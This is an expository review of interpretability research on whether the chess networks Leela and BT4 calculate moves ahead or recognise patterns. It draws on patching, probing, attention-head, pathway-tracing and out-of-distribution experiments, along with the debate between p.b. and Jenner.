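For type 1123456, Cruz trained probes to find the squares of the player's 3rd, 5th and 7th moves. Accuracy falls for each later move. The probe for the 7th move does only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights, which is little evidence that Leela represents that move in a form a simple probe can detect.

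In type 12345, probes find the 4th move of the line, which is the opponent's, less accurately than the 5th, which is the player's own. This would be odd if Leela played out the line one move at a time, because the 5th move often depends on the 4th. Leela may instead represent its own 5th move directly, or it may represent several possible replies by the opponent, which would make the actual one harder for the probes to find.

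Activation patching gives similar results on depth. Overwriting the activations on the 5th move's square lowers the log odds of the correct first move in most five-move types. The effect is strong in 11223, moderate in 11234 and barely visible in 11233. The effect of patching the 7th move's square is small in most types.

Cruz explains these differences by the last three moves of the line:

- **AAC:** the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, and the player then moves elsewhere. The last square matters most in this pattern.
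- **ABC:** all three moves end on different squares, and the effect is usually smaller.
- **ACC:** the player's last move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to, usually as a capture. This pattern has the weakest effect.

The order holds for the 3rd and 5th moves. For the 7th, ACC is still weakest, but the other two are about equal. Leela therefore seems to process a sacrifice on the player's second turn much like one on the first, which suggests that it reuses a mechanism at different depths.

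Puzzles can't provide a single number for how many moves ahead Leela looks. There is strong evidence that it looks ahead to the 3rd move in puzzles with sacrifices, and some types of puzzle also provide evidence for the 5th. The 7th move is close to the limit of what these methods can detect. Cruz's statement that Leela processes information "up to seven moves ahead" therefore describes the furthest detectable effect, not a distance at which Leela reliably calculates.

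### Different heads for different puzzles

Cruz also patched one attention head at a time. The table lists the heads with a strong effect in some of the types.

| Puzzle type | Heads with a strong effect |
|---|---|
| 112 | L12H12 |
| 111 | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 and 123 | None |
| 11223 and 11233 | L12H12 and L13H3 |
| 11234 | L12H12, L13H3 and L12H17 |
| 11222 and 12223 | L12H17 |
| 12233 and 12234 | None |

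Among three-move puzzles, L12H12 has its largest effect in type 112, where patching it lowers the log odds by 0.73 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to about 33%. It matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 matters mostly in longer lines without a mate.

In types 122 and 123, no single head has a strong effect. Several heads may do the same job, so the others make up for the loss of one, or Leela may solve these puzzles in another way. The square of the 3rd move matters somewhat in type 123, so some information probably leaves that square by a route this experiment can't isolate. Either way, L12H12 can't be Leela's general mechanism for looking ahead.

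In longer puzzles, L12H12 also carries information from later moves. In type 11223, it connects the 5th move's square to the squares of the 3rd and 1st moves. A head acts only once in a forward pass, so L12H12 can't bring information from the 5th move's square to the 3rd's and then pass it on to the 1st's. L13H3, one layer later, could do the second step, since it carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's in this type. Cruz did not test whether the two heads work together this way.

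Some types don't fit the pattern. In 12334, L12H12 works mainly from the 3rd move, although Cruz's hypothesis predicts the 5th. In 12344, its role is unclear.

### Two lines in one position

To look for alternatives, Cruz needed positions where Leela splits its probability between two lines. Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%. After either move, it had to give one reply at least 70%, and then one follow-up at least 70%. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and neither the correct line nor the alternative could depend on an immediate mate. Of more than 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

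For each puzzle, Cruz made a small change to the board that left both first moves legal but much less attractive. Because this change damages both lines, Cruz separated them by patching in activations from the altered board one square at a time. This made it possible to damage the third move of line B while leaving the squares of line A alone.

Overwriting the square of B's first move consistently made A's first move more likely. Overwriting the square of B's third move often did so too, and the same happened with the lines reversed. Leela thus uses information tied to the later part of a line that it may not play, which is hard to explain if it only ever follows its preferred line.

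But the result doesn't require the network to compare the lines internally. Leela's output layer gives each legal move a score $s$ and converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(A) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B} + \sum_{\text{other moves}} e^{s}}$$

Suppose both first moves have a probability of 45% and all other moves share 10%. If damage to B's third move lowers B's score by 1 and leaves every other score alone, A's probability becomes

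$$p(A) = \frac{0.45}{0.45 + 0.45\,e^{-1} + 0.10} \approx 0.63$$

A becomes much more likely even though nothing about A has changed. This would also happen in a network made only of heuristics. We would have to measure the raw scores to find out whether the lines influence each other before the output. Cruz reports log odds, which combine the two effects.

The results are also averages over puzzles, so they could show effects for both lines even if Leela followed only line A in half of the positions and only line B in the other half. The samples are small too, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles in the four groups for which Cruz shows patching results.

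In puzzles where both lines have the pattern AAC, attention head L12H12 connects the third move of each line to the first move of the same line, with little attention between the lines. This is what we would expect if Leela represented two lines side by side and scored their first moves separately.

Leela may handle checkmates differently. Cruz found no Lichess puzzle of type 112 in which Leela's top two moves both led to mate on the third move, so composed a few. In one of these, L12H12 also connected the third move of each mating line to the first move of the other line. Cruz suggests that Leela may be evaluating several winning lines together. However, attention weights only show where information can flow, and Leela played neither mate in that position until Cruz made its preferred rook moves less attractive.

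Cruz also found 10 puzzles in which one first move allows two different mates. In the clearest example, both mating squares add support for the first move. In a tree search, the second mate wouldn't raise the move's value, because a move that already wins by force can't become better. This looks more like adding up reasons for a move than taking the best continuation, although the effect was small.

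### Tracing whole moves through a larger network

These experiments start from squares and heads that the researchers chose in advance. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, April 2026) instead starts from a move and traces what supports it across an entire network. That network is BT4, the successor to the Leela network discussed so far. BT4 has 15 layers with 32 attention heads each.

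BT4 is strong at mating puzzles without external search. It scored 99.6% on mates in one, 97.0% on mates in two, 89.0% on mates in three, 77.6% on mates in four and 70.7% on mates in five. A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both players, but a puzzle score doesn't show that BT4 looks that far ahead. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids calling BT4 a "grandmaster" because its only reported games against a human outside online blitz are five against a player rated about 2100.

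The raw activations of a network are hard to read because each number usually takes part in many unrelated computations. Lin and colleagues therefore trained two kinds of substitute for the parts of each layer:

- **Transcoders** imitate the feed-forward parts. A transcoder has 16,384 possible features, but only 30 can be active on any one square. With so few active at once, each feature tends to stand for something specific, such as a square where the player's queen could give mate.
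- **Sparse attention modules** imitate the attention parts. They replace the 32 heads of a layer with 16,384 very simple ones, of which again 30 are active per square. Each carries a single number, so the researchers can see which square it came from. One of these, for example, carries a bishop's control of a square from the bishop to that square.

The substitutes account for more than 60% of the variation in the outputs of the parts they imitate. They fit worst in the attention parts of the middle layers, so the analysis misses some of the computation there.

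Lin and colleagues use the features to build a "reasoning pathway" for a chosen move:

1. They run the network on a position and list the active features.
2. They remove each feature's contribution in turn and record how much the probability of the move changes. They keep the most influential features, 200 of them in the detailed examples.
3. For each pair of remaining features, they remove the one in the earlier layer and measure how much the later one changes.
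4. They draw an arrow wherever the effect is large enough.

The result is a graph of features that affect the move and each other. In one example, BT4 finds the same kind of sacrifice as in the knight puzzle, with a knight going to g6 and a rook threatening mate on h4. The pathway contains rook-attack features on h4, a connection that carries information from there to g6, and the black pawn's control of g6. Earlier patching had missed the opponent's reply, and this is a step towards finding it. But the pawn already controls g6 in the present position, so this doesn't show that BT4 represents the board after the capture.

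### A mate in one at 28.8%

In another of their examples, White's queen can take a pawn on h7 and give checkmate at once. BT4 gives the mate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture with check on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

The pathway for the mate includes information about which pieces guard h7. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and Lin and colleagues found three features that carry this information from d3 to h7. Cutting those connections lowered the probability of the mate to 23.4%. Black's rook on f7 can't defend h7 because a knight on g7 blocks it. When the researchers took the signal that the rook protects g7 and copied it to h7, the probability fell to 9.3%.

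Then they removed White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, and the probability rose to 91.7%. Removing only the feature that detects this pawn raised it almost as much, to 90.6%.

Lin and colleagues explain that the pawn protects White's queen on h3 and makes BT4 treat the position as safe, so it misses the immediate win. This explanation accounts for little of the pawn's effect. When they directly suppressed the feature for the queen's protection, the mate's probability rose by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with more than 60 when they removed the pawn. And if removing the pawn simply made BT4 more likely to move the unprotected queen, the capture on d7 should have become more likely too, but its probability fell from 26.1% to 0.6%.

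A program that tried every move and checked for mate would always play this one, with or without the pawn. BT4 scores near-perfectly on mates in one, so this position is an exception, but the miss shows that the network doesn't run such a check reliably. The older Leela network has comparable lapses. Sandmann and colleagues found that it sometimes reaches the solution in its middle layers and then drops it.

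### What "parallel" pathways are

To see whether different moves depend on different computations, Lin and colleagues compared the pathways of BT4's two favourite moves in many positions. For each move, they took the set $V$ of its 100 most influential features and calculated the overlap:

$$O(V_1, V_2) = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

The overlap is 0% if the sets share no features and 100% if they are identical. The last column converts this percentage to a number of features.

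| Positions | Overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | About 13 |
| Confident: the top move leads by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | About 3 |
| Confused: it leads by at most 20 points | 8.39% | About 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | About 24 |
| Randomly chosen features, for comparison | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

Two further measures, *cohesion* and *coupling*, give the average relative change in a later feature after the removal of an earlier one. Cohesion is for features in the same pathway, and coupling is for features in different pathways. In confident positions, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%. Cohesion is also higher than coupling in the other groups.

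Lin and colleagues call this "parallel reasoning", meaning that BT4 processes the two moves in the same layers, mostly with separate features that have little effect on each other. The figures support that description, though the one for confident positions is the least informative. This is because when the top move leads by 80 percentage points, the second can have a probability of at most 10%, and its supposed pathway may be mostly noise.

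Some of the separation also follows from the network's design. Like the older Leela network, BT4 scores a move from its starting and ending squares, so the relevant features have to gather on those squares by the last layer, a convergence Lin and colleagues measured in 1,000 positions. Two moves with different squares will end up with different features even if a separate heuristic supports each one. The higher overlap for moves from the same square fits this explanation.

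A tree search has more structure. It branches on the player's moves and again on the opponent's replies, evaluates the positions at the ends, and passes the values back towards the start. In the simplest version, with one move and one reply, the value of a position $s$ is

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\, \min_{b}\, V(s_{ab})$$

where $a$ is the player's move, $b$ is the opponent's reply and $s_{ab}$ is the position after both. The minimum means that a move is only as good as its value against the best reply. The maximum then picks the best move. In MCTS, averages over simulations take the place of the minimum and maximum, but values still travel back from later positions to earlier ones.

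Low coupling between two first moves doesn't rule this out, because a tree search can also evaluate them separately until it chooses between them. But each pathway would then need its own branches, a value for each, and a step that combines them. Lin and colleagues did not identify such branches or values. A cohesive pathway could instead contain a single line or a collection of facts about the present position.

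### How much of the definition has been shown

Cruz's patching results make it likely that Leela represents two three-move lines in some tactical positions. There is only partial evidence for the other part of learned search, choosing between the lines by where they lead. The later moves of a line affect the score of its first move, and the output layer turns those scores into competing probabilities. This counts as comparing lines only on a generous reading, because nobody has shown that the score reflects an evaluation of the position at the end of the line, and scores compete this way in every policy network.

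The evidence is thinnest on whether Leela compares the opponent's possible replies. Both Jenner and Cruz selected puzzles with one clear reply, which removed the branching a search would have to handle. A useful test would give Black two plausible replies to a sacrifice, only one of which refutes it. If Leela judges the sacrifice by the reply that is worst for White, damaging its representation of the refutation should make it rate the sacrifice higher, while damaging its representation of the other reply should change little.

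The stricter definition by Hubinger and colleagues also requires an explicitly represented objective. Jenner writes in a post with colleagues that any search in Leela would be specific to chess and full of heuristics, and might not represent the goal of winning. Jenner also doubts that Leela contains a general search procedure that someone could redirect to another goal.

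## Is Leela calculating, or recognising patterns several moves long?

Patching and probing show that Leela stores information on the squares of future moves and uses it to pick the right move. Calculation would explain this, but so would a very detailed memory for tactics. A chess player posting as p.b. raised this objection in 2024, in the LessWrong comments on the post by Jenner and colleagues. On this view, Leela recognises positions in which a combination of several moves works, without working through them.

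### How a pattern could produce the same results

In p.b.'s account, a network could learn the knight puzzle gradually. It first learns that knight to g6 is often strong when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a white rook or queen can reach the h-file. It sometimes plays the sacrifice in positions where the move fails, and further training teaches it the exceptions. The move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4, where the rook has to land. The network ends up with many conditions for this one tactic, and some of them concern squares that the pieces haven't reached yet.

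Erasing the activations on h4 would harm such a network too, because it would remove information about whether the rook can land there. Any network that solves these puzzles must process this information somehow, so p.b. argues that the methods Jenner and colleagues used can't distinguish the two accounts, even in principle.

That goes slightly too far, because the argument doesn't predict that information about a piece on h6 would pass through h4 to reach g6, as much of it does in Leela. Jenner told Filan that such effects seem inexplicable unless the network considers future moves, but conceded that other explanations are hard to rule out.

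### The bishop that blocks the mate

The two accounts differ on how Leela would handle combinations that never occurred in training. Suppose no piece blocked a rook's mate in any of the training games. A pattern-recognising network may still have a general circuit (a part of the network with one particular job) that works out that a bishop on d2 can reach h6. But it would play the sacrifice, because it never learned that this bishop matters to the tactic. A network that calculates would need to know only that pieces can block checks. It would go through the knight move, the capture and the rook's check, find the bishop's reply, and reject the sacrifice.

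The difference is larger for long combinations. So many are possible that almost every deep one is new, and p.b. thinks pattern recognition could never find them. In a blitz game, p.b. would play the knight sacrifice after a glance at the conditions, whereas calculation takes effort but also works in unfamiliar positions.

Jenner doubts that there is a clear boundary between the two. A network that has seen one bishop block one rook's mate on h4 could learn any of these rules from it:

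- A bishop can block a rook's mate on h4, but the network doesn't apply this to a mate on h3.
- It can block a rook's mate anywhere on the h-file.
- It can block any rook's mate.
- The same applies when a bishop gives the mate.
- The same applies when a rook traps the queen instead of the king.

A player at the far end of this scale relies on tree search alone and finds a position hard only if there are many moves to consider. Jenner doesn't expect any real player, including humans, to be like that, and guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle. The main evidence is that the attention heads Jenner and colleagues describe, L12H12 and the piece-movement heads, do similar work in a broad range of positions. Jenner also cites the probe, with less confidence.

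The piece-movement heads aren't evidence against p.b.'s view, because the pattern-recognising network p.b. describes also has general circuits for where pieces can go. L12H12 is better evidence against it because this head links the squares of two different moves. However, Cruz found that among three-move puzzles, the head matters mainly in sacrifices where the first two moves land on the same square. This suggests that many sacrifices share a mechanism, which is more than a memory of separate tactics but much less than a general way of calculating.

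The features that Lin and colleagues found in BT4 also fit both readings. One marks squares that an enemy rook guards along its rank, and it was right in 99.3% of the cases they checked. When they copied this signal to h7 in the mate-in-one position, a feature for the queen's target square disappeared and a feature for mating squares weakened by 31.5%. BT4 therefore uses a general fact about rooks when it evaluates a particular mate. But an enemy piece guarding h7 often prevents a queen from giving mate there, so BT4 could have learned this exception from many examples.

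p.b. replies to Jenner that the objection holds without a sharp boundary between calculating and recognising patterns, as long as some networks clearly at the pattern-recognising end would produce the same experimental results. Researchers would have to test Leela on unfamiliar positions to find out where it belongs on the scale.

### A test with composed problems

In September 2024, p.b. published such a test, using both of Leela's outputs, the policy and the value. If the policy picks a mating move because the network has calculated the mate, the value output should rate the position as almost certainly won. A network that only recognises a pattern could pick the right move without rating the position as won.

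The test positions came from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers try to make the solutions hard to guess, and the positions often look unlike those in real games. From 193,704 problems, p.b. removed those with invented rules and checked the remaining solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White has an overwhelming advantage and only has to find the fastest mate, which Leela was never trained to do. Only 1,895 positions had a single winning move, and 1,274 of those were mates in fewer than ten moves by White.

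Leela's first choice was correct in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. That is impressive for positions this strange, but the other results didn't look like calculation:

- Leela solved deeper mates more often than shallower ones. For humans and search programs, mates usually get harder as they get longer.
- When Leela found the first move of a mate, it gave White a winning chance of about 40% on average, regardless of the mate's length. When it missed the move, the average was about 30%.
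- If White was far enough behind in material, the predicted winning chance dropped to zero, even in problems where Leela chose the right move.

A human who finds a mate stops worrying about material, but p.b. saw no sign of a similar change in Leela. Even the gap between 30% and 40% might exist only because the solved and missed problems differ in other ways, such as material. p.b. interprets this as Leela detecting many tactical motifs that might add up to an attack, without calculating whether they do.

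The result on depth is weak evidence. p.b. explains that the composer of a short problem has to put the surprise into the first move, while a longer problem leaves room for surprises later. So the first moves of deep mates may be easier to guess, which could hide any difficulty in calculating them. On ordinary mating puzzles, BT4's accuracy does fall with depth. This doesn't prove calculation either, because longer mates vary more and each kind occurs less often in training.

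The winning chances are harder to explain away. White wins by force in all of these positions, and a network that had followed the line to mate should be nearly certain of it. External search can also fail in composed positions. *Diversifying AI* (2023) found that AlphaZero misjudged drawn positions of a type named after the mathematician Roger Penrose. Its policy, its value output and the values from its external search all became more accurate after it trained on games that started from such positions. But this doesn't help much to explain the winning chances in forced mates, because a search that reaches checkmate doesn't have to judge whether the final position is good.

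Another possibility is that the policy uses information that the value output doesn't. The two outputs can disagree. Sandmann and colleagues studied 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of Leela finds the right move but the final policy drops it. In 97.0% of them, the value output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after Leela's choice. The value output had an advantage in this comparison because it evaluated the board after the first move had been played. The same comparison on p.b.'s problems would show whether Leela recognises the win one move later.

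### Jenner's reply and p.b.'s concession

Jenner thinks these problems are mostly too hard for Leela. Many of their first moves look natural, so Leela can play them without even a rough idea of why they work. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude such lucky successes by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. p.b. had considered a similar filter, but using it would have invited the complaint that the test included only puzzles that transformers are bad at.

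From this explanation, Jenner derived four predictions about p.b.'s problems:

1. The interventions from the original study would have smaller effects.
2. The weak network would give the right first move a noticeable probability.
3. Leela would be less confident in the right first move than in the original puzzles.
4. Leela would often go wrong later in the line, even after finding the first move.

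Jenner offered to test them if p.b. shared the positions, but neither reported any results in the exchange. The fourth prediction would be the easiest to check and perhaps the most informative. A network that found the first move by calculating the line should also find the later moves, because each turn leaves less to calculate.

p.b. and Jenner disagree less than p.b.'s test might suggest. p.b. concedes that the results also fit a mixture, in which Leela mostly relies on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps. Clear proof that Leela doesn't calculate would require control over its training data or much better tools for looking inside it. Still, p.b. thinks the test rules out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's success at puzzles. Jenner finds it plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, but doesn't think such unusual problems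 can rule out a larger contribution.

Both p.b. and Jenner also think that Leela mostly stores knowledge. According to p.b., a network turning into a search program should at some point discard patterns it no longer needs. Small networks trained on toy tasks do something like this when they "grok", switching from memorised examples to a general rule, but p.b. doubts that Leela does. Jenner doesn't accept that there must be such a turning point, but expects most of Leela's parameters to hold knowledge and patterns rather than clear-cut algorithms.

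Jenner's position is the better supported of the two on the puzzles Jenner and colleagues selected, where a weaker network fails and information about future moves follows a consistent path. The most direct evidence on whether Leela can calculate in unfamiliar positions is p.b.'s winning chances, which suggest that it usually can't.

### A network that never saw a second queen

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, had the control over training data that p.b. lacked, though for a different network. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, based on the design of Ruoss and colleagues, to predict the move Stockfish rates highest. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million training boards. The removed boards can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those where one side has two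 queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour.

They then tested the trained network on the missing kinds of board and on some much stranger ones. The network could choose illegal moves, so they measured how well it followed the rules separately from how well it chose among legal moves.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's top move | Is among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
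| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with boards of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

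On the unusual puzzles, the network matched Stockfish 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary ones. Mészáros and colleagues see this as compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. The result does show that the network had not simply stored whole boards. But the filter removed boards based on their pieces rather than their tactics. A second queen gives checkmate in the same ways as the first, and the network had trained on hundreds of millions of boards with at most one queen per side. It could therefore apply familiar tactics, which is different from working out that a bishop can spoil a mate without any training examples of one doing so.

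The network made four illegal moves on these puzzles, each time moving a pinned piece and exposing its own king to check. In one puzzle, it moved Black's queen from d5 to g2, which would have been checkmate if the queen had not been shielding Black's king from the white queen on b3. The network seems to have recognised the mating pattern but overlooked the pin, as p.b.'s account would predict. However, 342 of the positions contained a pinned piece, so it rarely made this mistake.

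The lower figures for game positions with extra pieces don't necessarily mean the moves were bad. A puzzle usually has one good move, but a player with two queens may have many ways to win, and Stockfish's top-ranked move is only one of them.

The crowded boards were a deliberately extreme test. Black has only a king, while White has a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights. White has roughly 60 to 70 legal moves on a typical board, so a player choosing at random would match Stockfish's top move about 1.5% of the time and pick one of its top ten about 15% of the time. The network's scores, 2.0% and 13.8%, are close to those rates. It usually made legal moves, but it seems to have had little ability to pick the best ones.

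Agreement with Stockfish is again a harsh measure, because White could win with many of these moves. The boards are also so strange that the network may not process them properly. Still, a player who could calculate from the rules would have an advantage here, since the pieces move as usual and Black has only a king to move.

### Chess960 and Horde

A similar contrast appears in whole games. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start but is otherwise much like ordinary chess. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Mészáros and colleagues entered their network in tournaments against five versions of Stockfish weakened by added noise. For Horde, they replaced Stockfish with a related engine that supports the variant.

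| Game | Place among six players | Tournament score | Legal moves | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | 61% | 99.92% | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 5th | 36% | 99.36% | 1571 |
| Horde | 6th | 15% | 95.96% | 1178 |

The network did much worse against Stockfish in Chess960 than in standard chess, but its Lichess ratings for the two games are almost equal. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because Stockfish searches the same way in both, while humans rely on familiar openings and patterns and so also play worse in Chess960. The ratings are weak support for this, because Lichess rates the two games separately and the opponents differed. Humans played 57% of the Chess960 games but 14% of the standard games at the fastest time control.

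The tournament result is more informative because the engines stayed the same. It suggests that the network depends more on familiar positions than a search program does. The network's first moves also suggest this. In 72% of the 959 shuffled starting positions, it pushed the c-pawn or d-pawn two squares, whereas Stockfish did so in only 28%. The network apparently kept playing its usual opening moves even though the pieces behind the pawns had changed places.

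Horde is less useful for telling calculation from pattern recognition. Black has to capture every pawn, but the network's input doesn't indicate that the rules have changed, so even perfect calculation would be directed at the wrong goal. The network nevertheless won 45 of its 250 games as Black, probably because capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too. As White it still had to checkmate a king, and it won 31 of 250 games. These figures come from the paper's results table. The text gives 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colours.

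### Following the rules and calculating with them

A network can nearly always tell from the current board whether a move is legal. It needs to know how the piece moves, where it stands and what is in its way. Pins and checks also require it to consider the board after the move, but only one move ahead. General circuits for piece movement are enough to judge legality in most cases, and both p.b. and Jenner expect Leela to have them.

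Calculating means applying the rules to the board that would follow a move, and then to the board after that. In the knight puzzle, Black's pawn must leave h7 before the rook's check can reach the king. A network might answer correctly when given each of these boards separately, but never connect them when given only the first. So a network must be able to follow the rules on new boards in order to calculate, but this ability is weak evidence that it does calculate.

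*Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, apparently a retitled version of the same study, separates the two abilities more clearly. It describes the network's rule-based reasoning as robust and its strategic reasoning as "more limited".

These results don't transfer directly to Leela. Mészáros's network is far weaker and learned only from Stockfish's top move in each position, so it may lack abilities that Leela has.

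### Experiments that could separate the two accounts

One of p.b.'s proposals is to train a network with two outputs, one that chooses moves and one that predicts whether a position leads to a forced mate. The training examples for mate prediction would leave out one tactical motif, but those for choosing moves would include it. A network that relies on patterns would still play the mating moves, but it would not have learned to connect them with mate. A network that looks ahead could follow its own chosen moves to the final position and detect the mate there.

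In that experiment, p.b. expects the network to predict few or none of these mates. Jenner expects it to succeed if the motif is narrow, but is less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. The result also depends on how much computation the two outputs share, so a success would be hard to interpret. The network may already compute a feature that marks the motif in order to choose the right move, and the mate output could use that feature without any calculation.

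Removing the motif from the training data for both outputs would avoid this problem. For example, researchers could filter out every position in which a piece can block a rook's mate, but keep other mates and other blocked checks. They would then test whether the network rejects the knight sacrifice when Black has a bishop on d2. They could measure how far the network generalises along Jenner's scale by removing a narrower or broader group of positions. They could use the procedure of Mészáros and colleagues, changing little more than the filter.

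Another of p.b.'s ideas is to fine-tune Leela (train it further) on helpmates, problems in which the pieces move as usual but both players cooperate to get one of them checkmated. A general look-ahead procedure should adapt quickly, while many stored tactics would become useless. But p.b. admits that the result would probably be hard to interpret. Jenner expects Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, but mostly because of knowledge closer to pattern recognition, so fast learning would not settle the dispute.

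No published study appears to have run either experiment on a chess network. The closest studies change the difficulty of the puzzles or the rules of the game instead of removing a tactic. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) trained recurrent networks on the first 600,000 puzzles of a set and gave them extra iterations on harder ones to see whether more computation would help. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), an improved design raised puzzle accuracy by 4%. Its accuracy stayed steady as iterations increased, while that of earlier designs fell sharply after about 70. Steady accuracy shows that extra iterations do no harm, but accuracy should rise if the network uses them to calculate further. Harder puzzles may also contain familiar motifs. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* changes the rules and keeps the positions the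 same, but it tests language models.

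## Does the look-ahead decide which move is played?

A network can hold information about a winning line and still play something else. Jenner and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela solves, where the look-ahead and the final choice agree, so their results can't show which would determine the move if they disagreed. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tracked the choice of move through Leela's layers and found that playing strength rises strongly from earlier to later layers. They have since revised the paper, most recently in November 2026, and renamed it *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. It now centres on puzzles in which the right move ranks first in a middle layer but not in the output.

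### Reading a move from every layer

Their method is the logit lens, which reads a network's intermediate layers through its output head. In most language models this is easy, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Leela's layers also rescale the whole stream after each addition:

$$h'_{\ell} = \mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Att}(h_{\ell-1})\big), \qquad h_{\ell} = \mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{FF}(h'_{\ell})\big)$$

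Here $h_\ell$ is the list of activations for a square after layer $\ell$, Att and FF are the attention and feed-forward parts, and $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34. LN, or layer normalisation, gives the list a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each number by a learned factor. If activations from layer 8 went straight to the policy output, they would miss all the later rescalings. Sandmann and colleagues therefore pass them through the remaining layers, keeping the learned factors but setting the attention and feed-forward contributions to zero.

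They also drop the constants that the later normalisations would add. Keeping the constants changes the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. A common alternative is to train a small decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output, but this would tend to hide the disagreements they wanted to study.

The researchers then let the policies from different layers play each other in a tournament.

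| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14, the actual output | 2268 |

Strength rises by only 124 points between layers 5 and 11, then by 1,151 points over the last three layers. The last layer alone adds 598 points, which gives the full network an expected score of 97% against the policy read out one layer earlier. Bots that played these policies on Lichess showed a similar jump.

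The middle layers may contain more useful chess knowledge than their low ratings suggest. Training connected the policy output only to the last layer, so earlier layers may hold information in a form that the output can't decode. In 10,000 positions from engine games, the early layers' ranking of the moves correlates negatively with the final ranking, and the correlation stays low until about layer 12.

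One solved puzzle closely resembles the knight sacrifice on g6. Black gives up a knight on g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h6. The sacrifice first leads at layer 6, with 27%. At layers 9 and 10 it falls behind a queen check that loses the queen. At layer 12 rook to h6 leads with 52%. The sacrifice retakes the lead only after that, and reaches 88% in the output.

Rook to h6 is the third move of the combination, played two moves too early. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the move may be attractive in itself because it puts pressure on the king along the h-file. Alternatively, Leela may represent the rook's later move to h6 in much the same form as a candidate for the current move, so the lens picks it up as one. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

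### A mate that disappears

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the right first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They chose hard puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had done. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, which means it could follow the winning line after someone else had started it. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and the corresponding set of solved puzzles has 23,601.

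In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. In 68.3%, Leela plays a quiet move instead.

In the main example, Black can force mate in two by taking on f1 with the queen, which gives check. Every other move leaves Black losing. The table tracks this capture, a queen capture on h2, and a queen retreat to c8, which Leela finally prefers.

| Policy read after | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 (loses) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
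|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14, output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The winning move ranks first in every layer from 0 to 13 but fourth in the output, behind two queen retreats and a rook move to d7. Stockfish rates the position after the queen's retreat to c8 as almost five pawns worse for Black.

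### Repeating the look-ahead tests

One possible explanation is that Leela's look-ahead fails in these positions. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, attention and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles. They used the original network with its game history, whereas the earlier team had used a copy trained to ignore that history.

Overwriting the target square of the 3rd move again had an unusually large effect. The researchers counted a puzzle as showing look-ahead if this overwrite lowered the log odds of the right move further than 95% of the same overwrites on random squares did. By that standard, 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles in the patching test show look-ahead.

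In attention head L12H12, one connection carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's. Cutting it lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, about as often as in the original study. In 61.6% of puzzles, this connection mattered more than the head's other 4,095 together. In the mate-in-two example, cutting it lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

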